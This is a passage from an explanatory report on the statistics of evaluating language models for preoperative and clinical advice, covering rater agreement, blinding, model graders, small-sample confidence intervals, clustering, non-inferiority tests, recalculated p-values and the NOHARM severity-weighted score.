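A is the variation between answers, R is the variation from some raters being stricter than others, E is the remaining error, and k is the number of raters averaged. If A is 1 and R and E add up to 0.5, the ICC is 0.67 for a single rater and 0.86 for the average of three. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning, uses both versions. The single-rater figure applies to the reviewer a model would replace, while the averaged figure applies to the combined score used to check the model. A study that reports only the averaged figure makes individual raters look more reliable than they are.

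### Consistency is a different matter

In their second study, Ke and colleagues report an interrater reliability (IRR) of 0.93 for GPT-4 on fitness for surgery. This is the percentage agreement among GPT-4's repeated answers, with no correction for chance. Despite its name, it measures the model's consistency rather than agreement between graders. The researchers likewise compared the doctors' answers with each other. The table lists the IRR beside the share of answers that were correct.

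| Item | Agreement among doctors | Doctors correct | Agreement among GPT-4's runs | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness for surgery | 0.90 | 86.6% | 0.93 | 96.4% |
| Fasting | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Carbohydrate drink | 0.69 | 71% | 0.86 | 70% |
| Medicines | 0.96 | 98% | 0.96 | 91% |
| Healthcare team | 0.81 | 79% | 0.96 | 84% |
| Conditions to improve | 0.56 | 55% | 0.92 | 71% |

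The 0.93 is consistent with the share of paired runs that gave the same verdict. Four runs on one patient make six pairs, so 14 patients make 84. If two patients each got one wrong verdict in four runs, three of the six pairs for each would disagree, leaving 78 of 84 pairs in agreement, or 93%. Those two errors would also leave 54 of 56 verdicts correct, which matches the published 96.4%. Like the S.C.O.R.E. rating for reproducibility, the 0.93 doesn't measure whether the repeated answers were right.

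In the last row, GPT-4's runs agreed 92% of the time on conditions to improve, but only 71% of its answers were right, so it mostly repeated the same mistakes. The doctors agreed with each other 56% of the time. If that figure compares right-or-wrong marks, as the totals suggest, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement (0.55² + 0.45²), so the doctors' omissions were largely unrelated. In a clinic, a second doctor could catch many of the first doctor's omissions, but running GPT-4 again would catch few of its omissions.

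None of these figures measures inter-rater agreement in the usual sense, which is whether two graders would give the same mark to the same answer. The paper reports no such figure for its right-or-wrong marks.

### Who graded, and what they knew

Five of the study's authors helped grade the models. This is common, and people who know a hospital's protocols well may be the best qualified to apply them. But they also have a reason to want the system to succeed, which could affect how they grade borderline answers against the 75% pass mark. The S.C.O.R.E. scale, which was still unpublished, raises a similar concern because two of its developers co-authored the study. Daniel Ting helped conceive the study, and Kabilan Elangovan helped lead the programming.

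Blinding the graders, by hiding the source of each answer from them, would have reduced these concerns. The preprint describes blinding only for the doctors who wrote the comparison answers, who didn't know the study's objectives. It doesn't report whether the graders knew which answers came from a model. The result may still be right, but readers can't rule out some favouritism, especially on items where GPT-4 and the doctors were only a few points apart.

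Removing the labels might not have hidden which answers came from GPT-4. It wrote full sentences and gave reasons, while a busy junior doctor probably writes something closer to the key's "Book Post-op HD". Length is another clue, as it probably was with the long baseline answers in the second Mayo study.

### A benchmark that tested its own blinding

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested six systems against the German guideline on mouth cancer and, unusually, checked whether its blinding had worked. Each system answered 50 questions three times, for a total of 900 answers. The questions covered 17 topics, from risk factors to follow-up, and two reviewers took the correct answers from the guideline. A custom version of ChatGPT could search the guideline, and ConsensusGPT could search the scientific literature. DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral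 Small 3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B relied on their training alone.

Three oral and maxillofacial surgeons, none of whom had helped write the questions, practised together on ten pilot answers. Each then separately rated all 900 answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity. The custom ChatGPT averaged 3.80 for accuracy, ConsensusGPT averaged 3.50, and the other four averaged between 2.54 and 2.86.

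The raters agreed closely on accuracy and comprehensiveness, but less on clarity. The ICC for their average was 0.96 for accuracy, 0.97 for comprehensiveness and 0.74 for clarity, which corresponds to about 0.89, 0.91 and 0.48 for a single rater. Agreement on clarity was probably lowest because nearly every answer was clear. The six systems' average clarity scores ranged only from 4.76 to 4.92, so there was little real variation for the raters to agree on. A low kappa has the same cause when most answers are good.

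The raters saw code letters instead of model names. But the custom ChatGPT cited the guideline in 89% of its answers, compared with 6% to 25% for the other systems, so the letters did little to conceal which answers were its own. For a second round, the researchers used a program to remove the citations. They also added a paired experiment, in which five models (the four without search, plus GPT-5) answered the questions with and without access to the guideline. Three further set-ups brought the total to 650 answers. The same experts rated them all and, for each answer in the paired experiment, guessed whether the model had had access to the guideline. They were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

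Experts probably recognised the answers written with the guideline partly by their length. These averaged 264 words, compared with 484 for answers written without it, and were longer in only 4% of pairs. The researchers suspect that experts also recognise them because they are better grounded and more complete. If so, editing can't fully hide the source, because the qualities that reveal it are the ones raters are supposed to judge.

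The raters' standards also shifted. The custom ChatGPT's average accuracy score rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second, which the researchers consider consistent with expectation bias. Agreement was excellent in both rounds, but three raters who all expect the guideline to help can agree almost perfectly and still all score too generously.

Because the blinding had failed, the researchers also had a language model grade the answers. They chose Claude Sonnet 5 because its developer, Anthropic, had no model in the test. They gave it the question, the correct answer and the response, but did not tell it which system wrote the response or whether that system had the guideline. The table gives the accuracy scores it assigned and the share of answers in which it found a hallucination. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true values compatible with the data.

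| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Change | Hallucinations without and with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | +0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26%, 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | +0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36%, 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | +0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64%, 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | +0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58%, 6% |
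| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | +0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28%, 4% |
| **All five** | | | **+0.64 (0.47 to 0.80)** | **42%, 4%** |

The experts' ratings gave almost the same average gain, 0.61 points (0.49 to 0.74), and Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with theirs. This agreement is less reassuring because the experts' blinding had failed and, as the researchers acknowledge, Claude may share the experts' bias. Claude and the experts also compared the answers with a key taken from the guideline, so both may have favoured answers that repeated its wording. Length doesn't explain the gain. Automated graders tend to favour long answers, but longer answers scored slightly lower here, and the gain was still 0.48 points after adjusting for length.

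Comparing the same model with and without the guideline changed the result more than switching graders did. In the first round, the custom ChatGPT scored 0.97 points above the average of the other five systems. It runs on GPT-5, and when the researchers gave GPT-5 the guideline through their own search system, its score from Claude rose by only 0.30, which could be due to chance. Much of the first gap may therefore have come from a stronger base model, although GPT-5 started at 4.18, which left little room to improve.

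The experts' and Claude's hallucination rates are harder to reconcile. In the first round, the experts found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers, though they rated those answers 2.63 for accuracy on average, on a scale where 2 means "mostly incorrect". In the paired experiment, Claude found hallucinations in 36% of Mistral's answers without the guideline. Both definitions of hallucination included claims that contradict the correct answer, so the experts had apparently applied the label only to more obvious fabrications. In the second round, they flagged 16.5% of all answers, close to Claude's 18.2%. The way a panel interprets its instructions can evidently change the hallucination rate several-fold.

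The researchers give most weight to measures that need no grader. For example, the search system ranked the right passage among its top five results for 92% of questions. A rater's expectations can't bias such measures, but they can't show whether the final advice was right.

### A model that checks text against a physicians' list

An automated grader scores NOHARM, a benchmark of potential harm in advice to doctors, but physicians made the clinical judgments beforehand. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues drew up 4,249 possible actions for 100 cases based on real consultations. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential) without seeing each other's ratings. For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three ratings were within two points of each other. An error counts as severe only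 if all three physicians rated it severe.

The grader has a narrower task, in which Gemini 3 Flash breaks an answer into separate actions and matches them to the list, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviews the result. Each listed action is marked as not addressed, partially addressed or fully addressed. The team checked the grader against 1,410 labels from three physicians. Its average weighted kappa with the physicians was 0.804, while the physicians' average with each other was 0.784. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, the grader's average was 0.816. Weighted kappa counts "partially" against "fully" as a smaller disagreement than "not" against "fully".

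The grader therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, although a difference of 0.02 is no evidence that it was better. Its task required careful reading more than medical judgment, because it only had to check whether a plan included a urine culture after physicians had decided whether the patient needed one.

The model grader was also strict. Wu and colleagues found that it often counted an action as missing when the answer implied the action without stating it, as GPT-4's answer arguably did with the blood sugar test in the sinus case. This inflates the number of omissions, but matters little for ranking systems if it affects all of them equally. A model grader may also favour answers from models in its own family. The team tested for this, and OpenAI's models still ranked highest when Claude or Gemini did the grading.

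### Reports that models hardly agree at all

In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models rate 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm. The models' scores differed widely. Gemma's scores for social harm averaged about twice the group's mean, while Qwen's scores for informational harm, such as factual mistakes, averaged 0.4 times the mean. The paper also cites an agreement of 0.042 between model graders, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding about medical answers.

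The Krippendorff's alpha of 0.042 comes from *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026), in which nine models scored 120 items three times each. The items are described as combinations of a video and a "pack", which don't sound like medical advice. Krippendorff's alpha resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters and graded scales. By convention, 0.67 is acceptable and 0.80 is good, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. Each model was nevertheless consistent with itself. A classifier given only the scores could identify the model that produced them with 77% accuracy.

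Other studies report better agreement. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), pairs of model graders had correlations between 0.78 and 0.90, even though Gemini's scores were about 0.12 higher on average than those of two DeepSeek models. A constant gap doesn't affect a ranking, but it changes how many answers cross a fixed line, such as the 0.4 at which Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa class an answer as critical. Disagreement doesn't always come from a constant gap. On one measure in *MÖVE*, three model graders had an alpha of only 0.42, and they disagreed about the ranking as much as about the scores.

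Nasser's 0.042 and NOHARM's 0.804 are compatible because the graders had different tasks. NOHARM's grader looked for a specific action in a text, and different models agreed closely on this task. Nasser's models rated quality, and the five in *No-Harm-Jury* rated how harmful an answer was. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa use the median of the five scores so that one extreme score can't determine the result. But they had no physicians' labels to compare the median with, and it can't correct a mistake that most of the models share.

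A model can therefore take over matching answers to a key that clinicians have written, provided clinicians check a sample that contains enough bad answers. The evidence doesn't support letting it decide alone which advice is dangerous. Neither agreement among models nor repeatable scoring can replace the clinicians' check. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that five model graders agreed more with each other, but not with humans, after their scoring instructions were clarified. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a grader that always prefers the first of two answers, which would be perfectly repeatable and completely biased.

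How closely a model's scores match human ratings also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average rating was reliable, so noise alone does not explain the low correlations. Similarly, a model whose scores match anaesthetists' ratings of a leaflet's correctness may not predict well whether patients find it clear. Researchers would need patients' own ratings to find out.

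## What a small test can show: samples, repeats and significance

Even with perfect graders, a score from 14 patients depends on which patients were chosen. If the Singapore team had drawn another 14 notes from the same clinic, GPT-4 and the doctors would probably have received different scores from the ones reported. Statistics can estimate the size of this variation if the analysis counts independent cases correctly.

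### The range around a score

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, produces ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. For a score p from n independent cases, the textbook formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In its first run, GPT-4 with international guidelines correctly assessed fitness for surgery in 13 of 14 patients (92.9%). The normal-approximation formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 106%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For 14 out of 14, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's accuracy.

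Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers shouldn't use this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated thousands of small tests in which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, ranges labelled 95% contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards 50% and never goes outside 0 to 100%:

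[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 14 | 67% to 104% | 60% to 96% |
| 13 of 14 | 79% to 106% | 69% to 99% |
| 14 of 14 | 100% to 100% | 78% to 100% |
| 196 of 200 (the Mayo chatbot AIVA on recovery questions) | 96% to 100% | 95% to 99% |

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, calculated by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and then updating on the results. For 13 correct answers out of 14, it runs from 68% to 98%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Under both intervals, a system with this score might be wrong for very few patients or for nearly a third of them.

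These ranges account only for chance in which cases the researchers sampled. Because the 14 Singapore patients all had different conditions, a rare disease counted as much as a common one. AIVA's range applies only to questions like those the Mayo team wrote, and patients may ask different ones.

### No errors in 14 cases

The graders found no critical medical errors in the answers from GPT-4 with international guidelines. A rate of zero still has an upper limit. If each case has a probability π of a dangerous error, the chance that n independent cases are all clean is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this chance to 5% and solve for π:

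upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Independent cases, all clean | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| 56 | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Fourteen clean cases are therefore compatible with a dangerous error in almost one patient in five. A hospital that wanted to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 clean cases. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is roughly how often children inhale stomach contents under anaesthesia, it would need about 30,000.

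Drug regulators use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that it also applies to subgroups. This matters for medical instructions because the hard rules often concern a few patients. If four of 14 patients took a diabetes drug and all four got safe advice, the exact upper limit for such patients would be 53%. (The 3/n shortcut would give 75%, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts it to samples above 30.)

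The 19% figure is an upper limit on the share of patients GPT-4 could endanger, given 14 cases with no errors found, and not an estimate of that share. The limit also assumes that the graders would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked before accepting a count of zero.

When a harm is common even without the treatment being tested, a study needs a comparison group rather than a target of zero cases. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* followed patients who had inhaled a painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the rule would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group that size regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group. Doctors make mistakes in preoperative instructions too, so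 a hospital also needs to know whether the model makes more of them than doctors do.

### Four runs on one patient are not four patients

GPT-4 gave 56 answers on fitness, from four runs on each scenario. These answers would be as informative as answers about 56 different patients only if mistakes on repeated runs of the same scenario were independent. Such mistakes are usually related, because a model that misreads a note once tends to misread it again.

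*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the survey statistician Kish's formula for the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of answers per scenario. The ICC is like the one for raters, but describes how alike the answers within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. If the ICC were 0.9, the design effect for four runs would be 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7, and 56 answers would carry the information of 56/3.7, or about 15, independent answers. The three extra runs on each patient would together have added about as much information as one more patient.

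The Singapore papers don't report this correlation, but the second preprint gives enough data to estimate it roughly. It lists how often GPT-4's repeated answers agreed, and correcting that rate for chance, as in Cohen's kappa, converts it to a correlation.

| Item | Right, of 56 | Agreement between runs | Estimated correlation | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate drink | 39 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 19 |
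| Medicines | 51 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 17 |
| Healthcare team | 47 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 16 |
| Conditions to improve | 40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Fitness for surgery | 54 | 0.93 | about 0 | 56 |

The five failures on medicines involved two patients. One patient's instructions failed all four times and another's failed once, which is the only pattern that fits an agreement of 0.96.

Fitness is the exception, because its two errors seem to have fallen on different patients, in one run each, which looks random. But an estimate based on two errors depends heavily on where they fall. If both had fallen on the same patient, the correlation would have been about 0.3 and the 56 answers would have had an effective sample size of 29.

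In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, warns against counting repeated answers to the same question as separate questions, and recommends averaging the runs for each question and calculating the uncertainty from those averages. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, a similar correction for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34.

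Repeats are still useful because they show whether an answer is stable and reduce the noise in each patient's score. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the overall score. Even unlimited runs would reduce it by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Answers pooled across items are even more clustered. In the first Singapore study, GPT-4 with retrieval gave 336 answers, 24 for each patient. The 900 answers in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* came from only 50 questions.

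Software can adjust for clusters, but the standard adjustment needs many of them. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also found that adjusted intervals were unreliable in small tests. No formula can fully compensate for having only 14 patients.

### "Not significantly different" and "not worse"

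Ke and colleagues conclude in their first study that GPT-4 with retrieval was non-inferior to the junior doctors, citing a p-value of 0.610. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. A high p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but in a small test they may also be compatible with a very large one.

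Suppose a model is right for 10 of 14 patients and doctors are right for 13 of another 14. The model is 21 percentage points worse, yet Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.33. By the reasoning in the first study, this model would also be non-inferior, and smaller tests would be easier to pass.

In a proper non-inferiority test, researchers set a margin before they see any results. The margin is the largest loss of accuracy that the hospital would accept. They then calculate a confidence interval for the model's accuracy minus the doctors'. If the margin is 5 percentage points, the whole interval has to lie above −5. The first study has no margin, so it is not a proper non-inferiority test.

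Its p-value is also wrong. GPT-4 with retrieval got 307 answers right and 29 wrong, and the doctors got 290 right and 46 wrong. The usual chi-square test with a correction for small samples gives

χ² = 672 × (|307 × 46 − 29 × 290| − 336)² / (336 × 336 × 597 × 75) = 3.84

and p = 0.050. The paper prints 0.260 and 0.610. Five of the six rows for individual items in the same table do match this formula, so the mistake probably affects only the total. Oddly, it made GPT-4's result look weaker than it was.

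The recalculated difference is 5.1 points in GPT-4's favour, with a 95% interval from +0.3 to +9.8 if all 672 answers are treated as independent. That interval would pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, and would even suggest that GPT-4 was slightly better. If the correlation among the 24 answers per patient were 0.2, however, the design effect would be 5.6 and the interval would widen to about −6 to +16, which fails the 5-point margin. The true interval may be narrower, because GPT-4 and the doctors answered the same 14 cases and may have done worse on the same ones. Calculating it would require the marks for each patient.

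For a test with independent cases, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / margin²

The 1.96 sets the risk of wrongly accepting a worse model at 2.5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so a model as good as the doctors would pass four times out of five. If both are right 90% of the time and the margin is 5 points, then n = 7.85 × 0.18 / 0.0025, or about 565 cases per group. A 2-point margin would need about 3,500. With 14 cases per group, the smallest margin that could be tested at 80% power is 32 points.

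Researchers can reduce these numbers by giving the model and the doctors the same cases. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because they remove differences in case difficulty. If the correlation between the model's marks and the doctors' were 0.5, about 283 shared cases would be enough.

The size of the margin is a clinical decision. With a 5-point margin, a clinic that sees 1,000 patients a month could give wrong instructions to up to 50 more of them. That might be tolerable for instructions about carbohydrate drinks, but hardly for instructions about blood thinners.

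### Recalculating p = 0.016

In the second study's main result, GPT-4 scored 96.4% on fitness for surgery and the doctors scored 86.6%. The preprint reports p = 0.016 for this difference, and the abstract that Ke and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* repeats all three figures. The preprint's supplement also reports an odds ratio of 4.84, which shows how the p-value was calculated.

GPT-4's 96.4% is 54 of 56 answers, and the eight doctors' 86.6% is 97 of 112. These counts give an odds ratio of (54 × 15)/(2 × 97), or 4.18, not 4.84.

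Treating the percentages as counts, with the decimals cut off, reproduces the published value. GPT-4's 96.4% right and 3.6% wrong become 96 and 3, and the doctors' 86.6% and 13.4% become 86 and 13. The odds ratio is then (96 × 13)/(3 × 86) = 4.84, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.016. The same procedure exactly reproduces 25 of the 30 odds ratios in the table. The other five, all for systems that scored 92.9%, come out as 2.43 instead of the printed 2.44.

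Entering percentages this way treats every group as about 99 independent answers, whatever its real size. A model that answered 14 cases once gets the same weight as eight doctors who gave 112 answers in total. The table repeats four of the tests with the likely real counts, and the preprint doesn't report these recalculated values.

| GPT-4 with international guidelines compared with | GPT-4 right | Other right | Printed p | Recalculated p |
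|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight doctors, fitness | 54/56 | 97/112 | 0.016 | 0.058 |
| Claude 3 Opus without guidelines, fitness | 54/56 | 12/14 | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| Junior doctors, conditions to improve | 40/56 | 31/56 | 0.026 | 0.12 |
| Junior doctors, medicines | 51/56 | 55/56 | 0.035 | 0.21 |

None of the four differences is significant at the usual level of 0.05. The result on medicines had favoured the doctors, so the correction isn't biased against GPT-4. GPT-4 scored higher than the doctors at judging fitness, with a p-value of 0.058. This doesn't mean they were equally good, but chance explains the gap more easily than the paper suggests.

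Clustering of answers by patient weakens the result further. The doctors' answers on fitness agreed with each other 90% of the time. If that figure covers all eight doctors, the correlation within each patient was about 0.57 and the design effect is about 5, so their 112 answers were equivalent to about 22 independent ones. A rough test with that number gives p = 0.2, though it ignores that GPT-4 judged the same patients.

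The simplest way to account for both the clustering and the pairing is to count patients. For each of the 14, a researcher can check whether GPT-4's four runs or the eight doctors were right more often. In a sign test, which treats each patient as a coin toss, GPT-4 would have to do better on at least six patients to reach p < 0.05, even if it did worse on none.

### Two patients behind the fitness score

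GPT-4 probably couldn't have outperformed the doctors on as many as six patients, because the doctors made mistakes on too few of the 14. A false negative here means passing a patient as fit who should wait, and a false positive means postponing a patient needlessly. Ke and colleagues report false negative rates of 25% for GPT-4 and 62.5% for the doctors, and no false positives for either.

GPT-4's rate meant that at most two of the 14 patients needed to wait. Neither of its two errors was a false positive, so both were false negatives, and exactly two patients needed to wait.

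The doctors' rate is harder to interpret because it could fit two or three patients. If it covers only the four junior doctors, it fits two patients and five misses out of eight, which matches the five errors they made on this decision in the first study. If it covers all eight doctors, it fits three patients and 15 misses out of 24, which accounts for all their errors but contradicts GPT-4's figures. The supplement doesn't give the number of patients, but two seems most likely.

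Ten of the 30 set-ups in the supplement scored 85.7% (12 of 14), the same as a program that passes every patient as fit, because two of the 14 patients needed to wait. The program would have scored 92.9% if only one patient had needed to wait, and 78.6% if three had. The ten set-ups may have judged each case on its merits and made two errors, but their scores can't distinguish this from passing everyone. Only six set-ups did better, each getting 13 of 14 right in its first run, one more than the program.

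Sensitivity, which measures how often a system catches patients who need to wait, is more informative. GPT-4 caught them in six of eight answers, or 75%, and the doctors caught them 37.5% of the time. The program that passes everyone catches none. GPT-4 looks much better than the doctors on this measure, which matters most to a patient with uncontrolled diabetes. But the eight answers came from only two patients, and even if they were independent, the Wilson interval for 75% would run from 41% to 93%.

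To measure a sensitivity of 75% to within 10 points either way, researchers would need about 72 patients who should wait. If two in every 14 patients should wait, finding that many would take about 500 clinic notes. Researchers could avoid most of this work by deliberately selecting patients who should wait, as long as they report the results for these patients separately from the results for patients who are fit.

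### Thirty comparisons

The supplement compares one set-up, GPT-4 using international guidelines, with the doctors and with 29 other set-ups of the ten models. Of the 30 p-values, 25 are below 0.05. Even if there were no real differences, 30 tests would produce one or two such values on average.

Holm's method corrects for making 30 comparisons by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every pair of models so that researchers can't restrict it to the comparisons they like.

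With the likely real counts, 10 of the 30 differences are significant before correction, and six remain significant after Holm's correction. All six involve versions of Llama 2 or Gemini 1.5 that scored 57% or less. The test could show that GPT-4 was better than weak systems, but it could not distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-4o, Claude 3, GPT-3.5 or the doctors, even when GPT-4's 56 answers were counted as independent.

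Picking a winner from many candidates also inflates the winner's score. If all 30 set-ups had a true accuracy of 80%, about six would still get 13 or 14 of the 14 cases right by luck. Six set-ups did score 13, though probably not all by luck, since the worst set-ups did so badly that the 30 can't have been equally good. The winner's four extra runs used the same 14 patients, so they couldn't remove luck that came from the choice of patients, as a rerun on new patients could.

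A larger study shows how hard it is to tell good systems apart. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions like those in American cardiology board exams. It used Wilson intervals, Holm's correction and McNemar's test, a paired test that counts only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong.

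The top model without retrieval, DeepSeek R1, got 86.9% right (83.4% to 89.7%), 6 points more than the runner-up, GPT-4o, which was a statistically significant difference. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's score by 4 points, but this gain wasn't significant even with 449 questions. The Singapore test couldn't detect a 4-point gain, because each patient changes the score by 7 points.

DeepSeek R1 also scored 9 points above the human average of 78%. Although the abstract describes it as outperforming that average, the paired test found no significant difference (p = 0.10). Part of the reason may be that McNemar's test needs a right or wrong result for each question, whereas the human data give the percentage of users who got each question right.

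### What 14 cases are good for

Small tests are much better at detecting frequent failures than at showing that failures are rare. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 14 independent cases is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁴.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 14 cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 13% |
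| 0.1% | 1.4% |

Llama2-13B with international guidelines judged fitness correctly for only four of 14 patients. Fisher's test comparing this result with a system that gets 13 right gives p = 0.001, so rejecting the model does not require 565 cases.

Medical researchers use pilot studies in the same way. Carter and Woolson describe a search for drugs to protect hearing during treatment with cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a candidate drug and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with that drug is below 31%. They accept less than 95% confidence because a false lead only results in another study. A hospital could similarly screen ten models on 14 cases and take the best three or four to a larger test.

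A single failure can also be more useful than the score. The PEACH team corrected the chatbot's advice on empagliflozin without needing a confidence interval, because the error and its cause were obvious. Reading individual responses helps improve prompts too. Ke and colleagues revised theirs repeatedly, looking at sample responses each time, until they were satisfied with the output.

Cases used to revise the prompt can't also provide the final score. A team that keeps changing the prompt until 14 cases come out right has fitted it to those patients, and the next patient may need a rule that none of the 14 needed. The team should set aside new cases before it starts and run them after the prompt is final.

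## Measuring potential harm and missing advice

An accuracy figure counts all mistakes equally, however many cases the test includes. Suppose two systems each tell 100 patients whether to have a carbohydrate drink before surgery and when to stop a blood thinner. Each system gets ten of its 200 instructions wrong and scores 95%. The first system's mistakes are all about the drink, so a few patients arrive hungrier than necessary or, if they have diabetes, with higher blood sugar. The second system's mistakes are all about the blood thinner, and those patients may bleed during the operation or have a stroke before it.

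A hospital could compare the two systems by the number of patients it expects each to harm seriously:

expected serious harm = Σ nᵢhᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of errors of type i, and hᵢ is the chance that one such error seriously harms the patient. If, for illustration, that chance were 1 in 10,000 for the drink and 1 in 50 for the blood thinner, ten errors of each type would lead to an average of 0.001 and 0.2 serious harms, a 200-fold difference. The real chances are seldom known, so researchers ask physicians to judge how bad each error could be.

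A system can get the blood thinner wrong by giving bad advice (an error of commission) or by never mentioning the drug (an error of omission). A patient whose instructions don't mention her blood thinner will probably keep taking it, just as she would if they told her to. But a grader who looks only for false statements will miss the omission. The Singapore rule on critical errors had the same weakness.

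### How NOHARM rates an action

The NOHARM benchmark counts both kinds of error. Its automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Wu and colleagues published it in December 2025 and revised it in mid-2026. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a question about a patient and a specialist replies after reading the chart. From 16,399 consultations, the team kept 4,356 that were recent and had a reply, then chose 149 with enough detail for specialists to review. They excluded any case that even one specialist objected to. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

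To list what a doctor might do in each case, the team asked eight language models for both good and bad suggestions. The team merged the resulting 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 actions, such as ordering a blood test or sending the patient to the emergency department. Twenty-nine physicians took part, and the 12,747 ratings amount to three for each action. The list may be missing essential actions that none of the models produced, and omitting those would not lower a system's score.

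The rating scale combines two older ones. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method has experts rate from 1 to 9 whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. The World Health Organization's patient safety classification grades harm by severity. Roughly, mild harm needs little or no treatment, moderate harm needs treatment or a longer hospital stay, and severe harm needs life-saving care, shortens life or causes major lasting damage.

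| Rating | Judgment | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Severe if the system leaves it out |
| 8 | Appropriate | Moderate if the system leaves it out |
| 7 | Appropriate | Mild if the system leaves it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither clearly helpful nor clearly harmful |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild if the system recommends it |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate if the system recommends it |
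| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe if the system recommends it |

The benchmark's threshold for a severe error is conservative, because all three physicians must agree on that rating. If they rate an action 9, 9 and 8, leaving it out counts as a moderate error, even though two of them thought the omission could cause severe harm.

### The severity-weighted score

The revised benchmark weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that an answer covers. Precision is the weighted share of the answer's recommendations that are appropriate, so harmful advice lowers it. F1 combines the two with the same formula as before.

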